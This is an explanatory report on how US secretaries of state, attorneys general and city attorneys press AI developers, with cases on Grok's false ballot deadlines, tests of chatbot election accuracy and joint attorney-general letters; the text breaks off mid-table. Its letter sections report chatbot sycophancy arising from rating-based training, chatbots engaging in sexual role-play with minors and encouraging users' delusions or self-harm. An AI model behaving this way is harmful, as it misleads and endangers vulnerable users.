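# State and local officials as informal enforcers of AI developer behaviour

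## Which state and local officials can press an AI company, and with what powers?

State and local officials in the United States press AI companies to change how their products behave. For example, a secretary of state may write to a developer about a chatbot's wrong answers on voting, a group of attorneys general may demand documents, or a city attorney may sue. Congress has passed no general AI law, while every state has a broad statute against deceptive business practices. Much of the pressure on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) therefore comes from state officials and a few big cities. Much of this pressure is informal. A company may change its product after receiving a letter, long before any judge decides whether the law required the change.

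Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's attorney general, gave the usual reason for states to act when he helped launch a bipartisan AI task force in November 2025: "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait." *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) lists three joint letters to technology companies between August and December 2025, each backed by more than forty attorneys general.

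### The offices

In most states the secretary of state runs elections, with authority over ballots, voter rolls and candidate filings. When a chatbot gives voters a wrong deadline, the secretary of state knows the correct one but has little power over the company. The office generally cannot sue over a misleading product or force a developer to hand over training records. It can publish a letter, ask for a meeting, offer correct information and refer the matter to the attorney general.

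The attorney general (AG) is the state's chief legal officer and the official an AI company has most reason to worry about. Voters elect the AG in forty-three states, according to *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (Citron, 2016), and the governor appoints the AG in most of the others. Danielle Citron, a law professor, interviewed AGs and their staff and filed records requests across the country to learn how they police privacy. AGs now use the same enforcement tools on AI. Citron argues that AGs move quickly partly because their staff answer to one boss, while a federal commission's staff must satisfy several members. The AG also answers to voters and often wants higher office, which she sees as another reason for the speed.

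AGs can also compel a company to hand over documents before they decide whether to sue it. They do this with a civil investigative demand, which *Open Casebook's Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a set of teaching materials, describes as a tool that most civil litigants lack. An ordinary plaintiff has to sue before getting the other side's documents.

City attorneys have this kind of power only where state law grants it, as California's does. *Public.Law's Business and Professions Code section 17204* lists who may sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, including the attorney general, district attorneys, the city attorney of any city with more than 750,000 people, and the city attorney of a combined city and county, which in practice means San Francisco. They sue in the name of the people of California, so their cases can cover harm outside the city. The Los Angeles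 City Attorney's Office brings such cases through its Public Rights Branch. Municipal agencies have narrower powers. They enforce local ordinances and decide what the city buys, so an agency can refuse a chatbot or write conditions into its contract, but it cannot order the developer to change the version everyone else uses.

### How a consumer-protection statute works

Lawyers call these statutes UDAP laws, for unfair and deceptive acts and practices. Most resemble section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces nationally. A practice is deceptive, roughly, if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. It is unfair if its harm to consumers outweighs its benefits.

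State AGs can challenge a practice as unfair even when it isn't deceptive, as a case Citron recounts shows. In 2001 ten AGs sued DoubleClick, an advertising company that used cookies to track people online. The FTC had dropped its own inquiry because DoubleClick had broken no promise, but the states argued that tracking people without clear notice was unfair anyway. DoubleClick settled and agreed to adopt a privacy policy, let people opt out and undergo three years of annual audits.

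In 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to invented personalities. According to *Bloomberg Government's Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), the state alleges that the company misled parents by presenting the service as safe and suitable for minors, and that the service's design draws children into emotional attachment. A company can answer a pure deception claim without changing the model, by withdrawing the promise or adding a warning. An unfairness claim challenges the model's behaviour itself, so an attorney general has less power over that behaviour in states that ban only deception.

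If the state wins, a judge can impose civil penalties and issue an injunction, a court order to stop a practice or take a specified step. Penalties usually accrue per violation. The maximum is $2,500 in California, according to the table on the *California Attorney General's Civil Fraud* page, and Citron cites $50,000 per unlawful act in Illinois. The total depends more on how many violations are counted than on the penalty for each. When Kamala Harris was California's AG, she threatened app makers with $2,500 for every download by a Californian. Counted that way, an app with a million downloads in the state faces a theoretical maximum of $2.5 billion. A judge may award far less or count violations differently, but the company can't be sure of that in advance.

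The statutes vary in strength, though. The National Consumer Law Center (2018) found that legislatures or courts in dozens of states had narrowed them or exempted whole industries, and that some states cap civil penalties at as little as $1,000. How the statutes apply to AI is also partly unsettled. California's AG has published an advisory taking the position that businesses are responsible for the output of their AI systems, according to a summary by CSAC, the association of the state's counties. This is the AG's interpretation of the law, and courts can disagree with it.

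### From letter to judgment

| Step | What the company must do | If it refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public letter | Nothing | The office may investigate |
| Investigative demand | Hand over documents or answers, or challenge the demand | A court can order compliance and punish defiance as contempt |
| Cease-and-desist letter | Nothing beyond what the law already required | The office may sue |
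| Lawsuit | Answer the complaint, and obey any injunction the judge issues | The state can win by default; breach of an injunction is contempt |
| Signed settlement out of court | Keep the promises in it | The office must usually go to court to enforce it |
| Consent judgment (a settlement that a court enters) | Keep its terms | The court can punish the breach as contempt |

Offices skip steps or take them in a different order. For example, Citron describes offices sending warning letters before any investigation, and an office in a hurry can go straight to court.

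The consumer-protection statute binds the company whether or not anyone writes a letter, and a letter adds no new duty. The investigative demand is the earliest step that does, and it only requires the company to provide information. A new duty to change the product arises when a judge issues an injunction or the company signs a settlement.

Attorneys general need little basis to open an investigation. Citron quotes the Supreme Court's old standard, which lets an agency investigate on mere suspicion, or just to check that nobody is breaking the law. An agency can also send demands to people it does not suspect if they probably have relevant information.

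A Supreme Court decision of 29 April 2026 gave some subpoena recipients a new way to resist. New Jersey's AG had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious non-profit that counsels pregnant women, for the names and employers of its donors, and had warned of contempt. First Choice sued in federal court, and the AG argued that the subpoena could not injure anyone until a state court enforced it. All nine justices disagreed, because the demand could deter donors as soon as the AG made it. *King & Spalding's Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) stresses that the ruling is narrow. The Court decided that First Choice could sue, but left open whether the subpoena was lawful. To sue on the same basis, an AI company would have to show a comparable burden on speech or association, which a request for safety-test results, for example, may not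 impose.

Most investigations that produce a result end in a settlement. The common form is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a signed promise to do or stop doing certain things, usually with a payment. In some states the AG has to offer one before suing. If the company breaks its promise, the breach typically counts as initial evidence that it violated the law, but the AG still has to bring a case. Citron thinks AG offices rely too heavily on such weak agreements. A consent judgment is stronger because its terms are already part of a court order, although the AG's office must still notice the breach.

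In a multistate action, a small executive committee of AG offices runs the investigation. The states send similar requests, share what they learn and negotiate together, but if they sue, each files its own suit. Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia dealt with Google this way after its Street View cars collected data from private wireless networks. Google signed an assurance, paid $7 million and set up a privacy programme with staff training and an employee in charge.

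### Why companies act on letters that bind no one

In 2012 California Attorney General Kamala Harris sent warning letters to 100 companies whose mobile apps lacked the privacy policy required by state law, and gave them thirty days to comply. She also named United Airlines on Twitter, and Citron reports that United had an accessible policy within a day. Delta did not respond to its letter, so Harris sued. Delta won because a California appeals court held in 2016 that federal airline law displaced the state's claim. United could presumably have raised the same defence, but it posted a policy instead. A letter can therefore get a result that the office could not have won in court, which is why officials like letters and critics distrust them.

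Publicity was part of the pressure there. It takes an official almost no effort, and a company that sells to families or schools cannot easily ignore a headline about children. The rest of the pressure comes from the threat of formal legal action. Weaver and colleagues report that Google settled with Texas for $1.375 billion and Meta for $1.4 billion, both over personal data, and any technology company that gets a letter from an attorney general knows of sums like these. Even a company that expects to win has to pay lawyers, let its engineers be questioned and hand over internal messages that may be used in someone else's lawsuit.

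In *Commandeering Federalism* (2016), the political scientist Paul Nolette describes state attorneys general acting together and threatening suits on untested legal theories to get companies to negotiate. The companies settle because they prefer one national deal to fifty separate fights, and they then urge as many states as possible to join. The model is the $206 billion tobacco settlement of 1998, which set national rules for an industry without a vote in Congress.

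An AI company has even more at stake when it plans to go public. Federal securities rules require it to describe material lawsuits in its prospectus, including proceedings it knows a government authority is contemplating. Not every AG's letter meets that test, but a specific threat over a main product might, and executives would rather tell investors that they have fixed the problem.

Changes often spread beyond the state that asked for them. A company may find it cheaper to adopt the strictest standard everywhere than to run different versions, a pattern that the political scientist David Vogel named the California effect. Citron quotes a Connecticut AG as saying that smaller states benefit too. The effect should be strong for a change to the model itself, since a developer normally serves the same model across the country, and weaker for an age check, which it can switch on in one state.

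Tim Wu, a law professor, argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that threats can be a good way to govern. He was writing about federal agencies, and by a threat he meant a warning letter, speech or private meeting in which a regulator signals that it may act against some conduct. He thought threats were best suited to rapidly changing industries, because a formal rule made too early fixes poor guesses into law for years, while waiting leaves the public without a say as the industry takes shape. He conceded that threats are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

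Jerry Brito replied in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law* (2014) that Wu had offered a false choice, because a regulator that lacks facts can investigate. Brito also revisited one of Wu's examples, a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The commission then extracted a settlement and $15,000 from a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Courts later held that the commission lacked the authority to impose rules of that kind.

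Brito's objection applies more strongly to attorneys general than to many agencies, since attorneys general can demand documents on suspicion alone. But an investigation takes months, and a developer may release several versions of a model in that time. Wu's argument seems right for a feature that was released last week and is already hurting people. It is weaker when officials have made the same complaint for two years and could have investigated, sued or asked the legislature for a statute. The First Amendment also limits the threats officials may make over what a chatbot says.

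Nolette objects on grounds of accountability that AGs negotiate behind closed doors and that the resulting codes of conduct only ever add duties. In several settlements, drug companies agreed to submit advertisements to the federal drug regulator in advance, a requirement that Congress had considered and rejected. Changes that companies make in response to a letter are even harder to scrutinise, because there may be no signed terms to read. The Institute for Legal Reform, a business advocacy group within the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that private lawyers drive many AG suits and that the penalties far exceed any harm. Kentucky's case does involve a private law firm, one with a leading role in the opioid and social media litigation, but the firm's involvement is little guide to whether the claims are sound.

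### Where a developer can change a product

Officials mostly complain about outputs, such as a wrong date, a sexual image, or a reply that encouraged a suicidal teenager. The developer then chooses where to intervene, which affects how thorough the fix is and how easily it can be undone.

Post-training, the deepest of the usual options, is the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, partly through human ratings of its answers. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare, comes at least partly from this stage, because raters often prefer agreeable answers. In December 2025, forty-two attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Such safeguards are hard to deliver without retraining, which takes time and can disturb other behaviour. That same month, OpenAI responded to concern about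 teenagers by adding principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. This step comes before training, and the principles help teenagers only to the extent that OpenAI gets its models to follow them.

All other changes are product-level, meaning they are made around the model. Developers put system instructions, text that users normally do not see, before each conversation. An engineer can edit them, or undo an edit, in minutes. If the chatbot searches the web, the developer can favour certain sources or attach a link, for instance to an official voting site. Output filters are separate programs that check requests and draft answers and can block them. They do not change the model's tendencies, and users look for wording that gets past them.

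Age limits restrict who can use the product. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats and would introduce new age checks. The value of such a ban depends on how well the checks work. A company can also withdraw a feature, either for everyone or in one place. Withdrawal is the bluntest remedy and the easiest for an outsider to verify. A state official testing a chatbot can see that a button is gone, but can't readily tell whether a better answer comes from retraining, a filter or a new instruction.

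### Five questions for each episode

Character.AI's ban is also a warning about assigning credit. By the time of the announcement, forty-four AGs had written to leading AI companies about children and chatbots, in August, and the FTC had opened an inquiry, in September. A bill to ban AI companions for minors reached the Senate in October. The forty-two AGs wrote to Character Technologies in December and Kentucky sued in 2026, so neither of those actions can have prompted the ban, although both could affect whether the company keeps it. For any case of this kind it helps to ask:

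1. What did the official ask for? "Protect children" and "link to the official voting site" are very different requests, and only the narrower one lets anybody check the result.
2. What changed, and at which point in the product? A company can truthfully announce a fix that consists of a single edited instruction.
3. Did the change come before or after the demand? Companies sometimes announce a planned change once a letter arrives, and officials sometimes write when a change is already under way.
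4. What other pressure was the company under? Private lawsuits, foreign regulators, advertisers, app stores and the press may all have been pushing the same way.
5. Did the change last? A new model can undo a fix without anyone having decided to, so the test has to be run again after each major release.

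## What changed when election officials complained about Grok's answers?

When President Joe Biden dropped his re-election campaign on 21 July 2024, users of X, formerly Twitter, asked its chatbot Grok whether there was still time to put a new candidate on the ballot. Grok answered that the deadline had passed in nine states: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. The deadline had not passed in any of them. Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and it carried a disclaimer telling them to verify its answers, but posts sharing this answer reached millions of people. These details come from a letter to X's owner, Elon Musk, signed by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) and the chief election officials of four other states.

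X had already corrected Grok's false answer when the secretaries of state sent their letter. A month after Biden's withdrawal, X told them that Grok would now send people with election questions to an official voting site. Press coverage credited the letter, which was partly right.

### From the false answer to the notice

Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, learned of the error when people asked his office to check the claim. A group of secretaries and their professional body, the National Association of Secretaries of State, then contacted X directly, according to a Guardian article that the Taipei Times (2024) reprinted. Simon described the company's response as the equivalent of a shoulder shrug. Grok kept repeating the answer until 31 July, when X corrected it. On 5 August the five secretaries sent their public letter. Simon's office told KARE 11 (2024), a Minnesota television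 station, that X had confirmed receiving the letter.

None of these accounts gives a date for the first private contact. It probably came before the correction, because the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) later accused X of delaying even after it learned the information was false. If so, the private complaint may have helped get the answer corrected, though slowly. Other people may also have reported the mistake, and X did not immediately respond to questions for Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024). The public letter can't have prompted the correction, because the letter came five days later.

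By then the secretaries wanted a safeguard against further mistakes. They asked X to direct Grok users with election questions to CanIVote.org, which their association runs. On 21 August, X's head of government affairs for the United States and Canada told Simon's office that the company had changed Grok to show a link to a different site, Vote.gov, when a question contained election-related terms. Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*, reported that the notice appeared above Grok's answers and referred users to the site for "accurate and up-to-date information" about the 2024 elections.

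### How much the letter achieved

The letter very probably prompted the notice. X made the change within sixteen days, it closely resembled what the letter requested, and according to the Minnesota statement, it followed "a request from several Secretaries of State". Grok was also drawing criticism that summer for its fake images of candidates, but a link to a voting site would have been an odd response to that criticism.

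The choice of site matters more to the states than to voters. Vote.gov and CanIVote.org both direct voters to local officials who can answer their questions, and the secretaries of state publicly called both sites trustworthy. But the secretaries control CanIVote.org through their association, while the federal government runs Vote.gov in partnership with its election-assistance and cybersecurity agencies. If a page on Vote.gov is out of date, a state has to ask the federal government to fix it.

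The notice is also a shallow fix. It was a product-level change, and Grok still wrote its own answers underneath, so a voter could see the right link followed by the wrong deadline. Fernando pointed out that the change also did nothing about the images. The secretaries did not ask for a more accurate model, and they conceded in their letter that any chatbot of this kind will make mistakes.

The officials also secured nothing for later elections. The notice mentioned only 2024, and X signed no agreement with the states. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, June 2026) found that xAI, which develops Grok, had no clear election policy, and cited a San Francisco Standard report that Grok would readily endorse candidates. The notice may have survived in some form, but the company had made no public commitment that officials could hold it to.

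### A request with no legal threat behind it

The secretaries cited no statute in their letter and threatened no penalty. Their offices generally can't sue, so they had little to threaten. An attorney general could have tried a consumer-protection claim on behalf of paying subscribers, but it would have been hard to win, given the disclaimer, the correction and the difficulty of naming anyone who had lost money or missed the chance to vote. Some states have laws on election deepfakes, but those cover fabricated media, not a chatbot's mistake about a deadline.

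The secretaries relied on embarrassment. They quoted a 2022 post in which Musk wrote that the platform must become "by far the most accurate source of information about the world". They noted that they served 37 million people and that OpenAI's ChatGPT already directed voters to CanIVote.org. Simon later said that calling out errors early and often makes the message more credible and forces a response.

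Four Democrats and one Republican, Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania, signed the letter, according to *Election officials urge Elon Musk to stop his AI chatbot* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024). The officials of Alabama, Indiana, Ohio and Texas did not sign, although Grok had also been wrong about their deadlines. A letter from all nine would have been harder to dismiss as partisan.

The small size of the request probably helped more than the publicity did. Adding a link takes little work, doesn't change the model and is unlikely to offend anyone, and a competitor had already added one. X was dismissive when officials privately reported an error, so there is little reason to think that a letter asking for something more demanding, such as retraining or a pause on election answers, would have worked as well.

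### OpenAI's voluntary arrangement

OpenAI (2024) had announced an arrangement with the secretaries' association on 15 January, six months before Grok's error. ChatGPT would direct people to the association's site, CanIVote.org, when they asked certain procedural questions, such as where to vote. This put the association's site in front of ChatGPT users and gave OpenAI a reliable place to send people whose questions its model might answer wrongly.

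The link did not appear at once. When journalists at a non-profit newsroom tested ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude early in 2024, both failed to link to the partner sites as their developers had promised, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* (2024). Some of the answers were still good. When asked where to vote in one postcode, ChatGPT named a specific government website and gave a valid phone number.

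OpenAI reported that roughly a million ChatGPT responses pointed to CanIVote.org in the month before the election. That figure doesn't measure how many voting questions got no link, or how many people followed one.

Cooperating with OpenAI thus got the secretaries more than their letter to Musk did, including the site they wanted. But the arrangement was no more secure, because OpenAI could change it at any time. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a different system, in which ChatGPT displays registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, with links to official sources. Democracy Works is a non-profit that compiles its data with state and local election officials. The document mentions the secretaries' association only in connection with cybersecurity briefings. The new system may well serve voters better than a bare link, since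 the data comes from the people who set the deadlines, but the states have less direct influence over it.

### Could anyone have seen the answers change?

Finding out whether a complaint changed a chatbot's answers requires a record of its earlier answers. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) recorded answers from 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. They wrote 573 election questions and asked each in 22 ways, almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024.

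Nobody could read that many answers, so the researchers used software to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine distance between each day's answer, *u*, and the model's average answer to the same question, *v*:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones about 1. A sudden, lasting jump in distance means the model has started to answer differently.

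The researchers found such jumps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October jump matches an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they could not explain the other two. They suggest that developers may sometimes adjust safeguards in response to political events. The 3 September jump may instead reflect a change in the researchers' own set-up. Several Claude and GPT models shifted that day, which would be a strange coincidence for two competing companies. The researchers were also querying fixed versions of at least two of the Claude models, and they switched to a new Perplexity model on the same date. The shift was slight. Both before and after it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote and failed to recognise Kamala Harris as the Democratic nominee.

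Grok was not among the 12 models, so the study can't show what X changed. Even if Grok had been included, the study would have missed the Vote.gov notice. The researchers sent their questions through developer interfaces, which programmers use to build on a model, and these bypass much of what a company adds to its public chatbot. The fees came to only about $33,500, on top of free credits from two of the companies, so the secretaries' association should be able to afford a smaller version that asks the public chatbots a few dozen questions about each state's rules. This would give officials a dated record to show a company.

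### How often chatbots get voting questions wrong

Other chatbots also gave wrong answers about voting in 2024. Early that year, researchers put voting questions to five chatbots and rated 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, VOA reported. Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, took part in the testing. Nevada has allowed people to register on election day since 2019, but four of the five chatbots gave a registration deadline weeks earlier. Aguilar told CBS News that this scared him. Such an error is worse than Grok's because it can stop someone from voting.

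On 18 July 2024, three days before Biden withdrew from the presidential race, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) tested five models on voting with a disability, where the rules are especially complicated. Results have since improved a great deal, though the rates below are not strictly comparable because each group defined failure differently.

| Test | Products | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
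| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOA's report, early 2024 | Five chatbots | Inaccurate | 51% |
| CDT, July 2024 | Five models, 77 questions | At least one insufficiency, most often incorrect information | 61% |
| States United, September and October 2025 | ChatGPT | Verifiable factual error | 8.2% |
| States United, September and October 2025 | Google AI | Verifiable factual error | 6.9% |
| States United, January and February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
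| McQue's report, October 2026 | Seven chatbots | Wrong or outdated | 14% |

For *AI and Elections* (2026), States United, a non-profit that supports state officials on election matters, put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google AI (the summaries that appear above ordinary search results). The first round produced 497 answers about six states. The second produced 402, almost all about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania.

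The fall to zero errors is less impressive than it looks because around 2 February, in the middle of the second round, Google began answering election questions with a bare list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were only links, and a response with no prose can hardly contain a factual error. The researchers counted incomplete answers separately from errors. When they asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, it left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time, mostly because Arizona's field was large and still changing.

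States United cared most about whether the chatbots sent voters to their state's election website. ChatGPT mentioned the site in 39.4% of its answers overall, but in 88.2% of its answers about where to vote, presumably because it couldn't match a voter's address to a precinct. So ChatGPT can refer people to the state reliably, though it didn't on most other questions. Google AI mentioned the site in 55.6% of its answers while it was still writing summaries, and in none after it switched to links.

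When the researchers asked Google AI why the format had changed, it mentioned both accuracy and making search easier to monetise. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of its developer's business decisions. Spot checks on the same days suggested that other topics still got written summaries. Bernard likewise found in June that Google's default search showed no AI text for election queries, while Gemini, Google's chatbot, answered them. Deliberate caution about elections therefore seems at least as likely as a commercial motive.

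### Why the two tests in 2026 disagree

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the public broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, eight months after States United found no errors, 14% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

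Part of the gap comes from the choice of products, since States United tested neither Claude nor Copilot. But ChatGPT was in both tests, and its error rate rose from zero to one in ten. It's unlikely to have become that much worse at reading election websites in eight months. The two tests asked different questions and defined errors differently, and a test that counts outdated but once-correct answers as errors will find more of them than one that counts only verifiable errors.

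Timing may matter too. In January and February, the rules for November were still far off. By the autumn, new district maps and changes in election law had left chatbots with more outdated information to repeat. OpenAI did not announce that its Democracy Works data was live until 20 October, so some of ChatGPT's October answers may predate that data.

Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

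Anthropic's objection is much the same as one Meta made to the early 2024 test, according to VOA. It has some merit, because Claude's public version shows a banner that sends voters to a Democracy Works service, and someone using the developer interface would not see it. But a banner doesn't make the answer beneath it correct, and the objection carries little weight here because the web results were comparable. Testers could avoid this dispute by using the product that voters use and recording the answer and any banner separately.

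The October result is the better guide for a voter in November 2026 because it covers more chatbots and is closer to the election. But States United's finding suggests that the best products can answer routine questions about a few states almost without error when the rules are stable.

### What officials ask for now

In 2026 secretaries of state have directed much of their public effort at voters. At their association's summer conference in July, Simon told ABC News (*Should you ask AI about voting?*, 2026) that the most trusted sources were the people who administer elections. New Hampshire's David Scanlan said his office was repeating the same message, which it had pushed hard after a 2024 robocall imitated Biden's voice. He also thought AI might eventually help officials get information to voters quickly.

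West Virginia's Kris Warner worried about incomplete questions. A voter in Harrison County who forgets to name the state could get the rules for one of the seven other states with a Harrison County. The chatbot has to ask which state the voter means, because correcting a fact would not solve this problem.

A US senator wrote to companies in March, mainly about deceptive media, but the most detailed request has come from outside government. In June two dozen civil-rights and voting groups signed Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026). It asks that chatbots send people to election offices or trusted non-partisan sources instead of answering questions about registration, eligibility, or when, where and how to vote. This goes well beyond what the five secretaries asked of Musk, who could satisfy them by adding a link and letting Grok keep answering.

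A flat refusal would prevent the kind of mistake Aguilar saw in Nevada, but it would also withhold a correct answer from many people who will never click the link. The States United results suggest that correct answers are now common. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving toward answering. They supplement their chatbots' answers with Democracy Works data or banners, and Bernard notes that both count refusals on some political topics as a sign of bias. Their approach seems better for voters if the chatbot takes its facts from election officials and links to the state's site every time. If it can't do that reliably, the groups' case for a refusal is strong, especially in the last weeks before an election, when a voter who is given a wrong date may have no time to recover.

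## What have attorneys general demanded in joint letters, and how did companies respond?

Attorneys general can sue, and they have asked for much more than the secretaries of state who wrote to Elon Musk, who requested one link and cited no law. In August 2025, forty-four attorneys general warned the main chatbot companies not to harm children. In December, forty-two sent the same companies a list of sixteen changes and asked them to commit to these by 16 January 2026. No company appears to have published a response to the list. OpenAI has since added protections for teenagers, but it had started adding them before the December letter and had other reasons to continue.

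### How attorneys general write a letter together

State offices draft these letters themselves and use the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) to collect signatures, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Under NAAG's 2025 procedure, a letter needed at least two Democratic and two Republican sponsors (NAAG, 2025). The sponsors supplied the draft and a summary, and had to allow at least ten business days for signatures. If thirty-six or more states signed, NAAG sent the letter on its own letterhead. Otherwise, the sponsors had to send it themselves. The May 2026 version of the procedure kept these thresholds (NAAG, 2026).

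Once the draft is circulating, any change, even a grammar correction, voids every signature. An office that supports fifteen requests but objects to the sixteenth has to sign the whole letter or stay out. Several footnotes in the December letter point to the wrong source, always two notes too early, perhaps because correcting them would have meant collecting forty-two signatures again.

Under the 2026 procedure, an authorised member of staff signs a joint letter by clicking a link and confirming. Because signing is so easy, forty signatures are poor evidence that forty offices would pay for an investigation, though they are good evidence that attorneys general of both parties see a problem. The procedure doesn't require letters to set a reply date, so the sponsors decide whether to include one.

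### The August letter

The August letter followed a Reuters report revealing an internal Meta policy that, in the words of the letter (NAAG, 2025), let AI assistants "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The attorneys general also cited two lawsuits, one alleging that a sexualised chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide and the other that a Character.AI chatbot had hinted that a teenager should kill his parents.

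Many of the signers had already written to Meta in May. In April, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexually explicit conversations with children, as 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* recounts. In the May letter, which the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published, the signers asked Meta whether it had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play, and whether any of that role-play was still available.

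The August letter contained no such questions, list of requests or reply date. In it, the attorneys general told companies "Don't hurt kids" and called this an easy bright line. That rule clearly prohibits a chatbot from flirting with an eight-year-old, but it is less help to a company deciding whether its chatbot may help a sixteen-year-old write a love scene.

The threat was equally general. The attorneys general promised to use "every facet of our authority", said that some of the conduct appeared to break criminal laws, and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." NAAG acknowledged in its press release that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action. The letter could still help the states in court, because a company that has received it will find it harder to claim ignorance.

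Meta's policy angered Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general and one of the sponsors. He said in Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that Meta's managers had adopted guidelines permitting the conduct. A written policy also makes a state's case easier because it shows that somebody made a decision.

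By then, however, Meta had already dropped the policy after Reuters asked about it, according to Reuters, so the letter did not prompt the change. Replika, a companion app, told 404 Media that it shared the attorneys general's commitment, served only adults and already had age checks and content filters. It announced no new measures.

### What the December letter says is going wrong

Forty-two attorneys general (2025), including those of the District of Columbia and three territories, signed the letter of 9 December. The Republican attorneys general of Pennsylvania and West Virginia and the Democratic attorneys general of New Jersey and Massachusetts led the group. They wrote to the same thirteen addressees as in August, although two of them, Luka and Replika, are a company and its product. This time they addressed the companies' lawyers instead of their chief executives.

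Thirty-four offices signed both letters, based on a comparison of the August signatures with the list in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Ten offices signed only the August letter, including Tennessee and North Carolina, which had sponsored it, and California, where eleven of the thirteen addressees are based.

The letter lists deaths, hospitalisations for psychosis and a poisoning that press and medical reports have linked to chatbots. It then gives ten examples of disturbing conversations with children's accounts. At least nine of the ten come from reports about Character.AI, which had announced in October that it would stop open-ended chats with minors. The examples are therefore weak evidence against the other companies.

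The attorneys general define sycophancy as a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval, especially by flattering users, "fueling anger" or "urging impulsive actions". They trace it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of post-training that uses ratings from paid raters, who compare answers, or from users, who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer typically trains a second model to predict which answers people will like, then adjusts the chatbot to score well on that prediction. If people tend to like answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. For example, a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him may click thumbs-up on a reply that takes the idea seriously and thumbs-down on one that doubts it.

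This account is sound, and most of it comes from the industry. The letter cites a study of sycophancy led by Anthropic researchers. It also cites OpenAI's explanation of a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The phrases about anger and impulsive actions are OpenAI's. Yet the attorneys general did not include among their sixteen requests that developers give ratings less weight in training. The closest request is to train the raters, which would do little about clicks from ordinary users.

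The letter's other definition, of "delusional output", is much worse. It covers any output that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including anthropomorphic outputs, in which the chatbot presents itself as human. Grok's wrong ballot deadlines would qualify, as would a mistaken boiling point and arguably a chatbot's remark that it is happy to help. The letter's own examples are far narrower, such as a chatbot reassuring a user that "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'". A definition limited to outputs that encourage a user's apparent delusion, or that claim to come from a real person, would have covered nearly everything the attorneys general described.

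### The laws behind it

The letter lists four duties under state law: to warn users of risks, to avoid marketing defective products, to refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and to protect children's privacy online. It also calls sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", a term usually used for interfaces that steer people against their own interests, such as by hiding the cancel button. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, warned clients that businesses offering someone else's chatbot to consumers might also be liable.

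The comparison is imperfect because a designer hides a cancel button on purpose, while the letter describes sycophancy as unintended. This difference probably wouldn't defeat an unfairness claim, which generally requires no proof of intent.

The criminal theories look weaker. On suicide, the letter cites Michelle Carter, whom a Massachusetts judge convicted of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend by phone to go through with killing himself. But Carter knew whom she was talking to and what he was doing, while a developer usually learns of a conversation afterwards, if at all. The letter also cites Maryland's and Vermont's laws on designing online services for children, though Vermont's was not due to take effect until January 2027.

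### Testing the sixteen requests

| Kind | What the letter asks for | Could a developer do it? | Could an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Safety tests before release, with published results | Yes | The results, yes; whether the tests were hard enough, only with access |
| Outside audits | Audits and child-safety assessments that regulators can see; freedom for researchers to test models before release and publish | Yes, at some cost in time and money | Yes |
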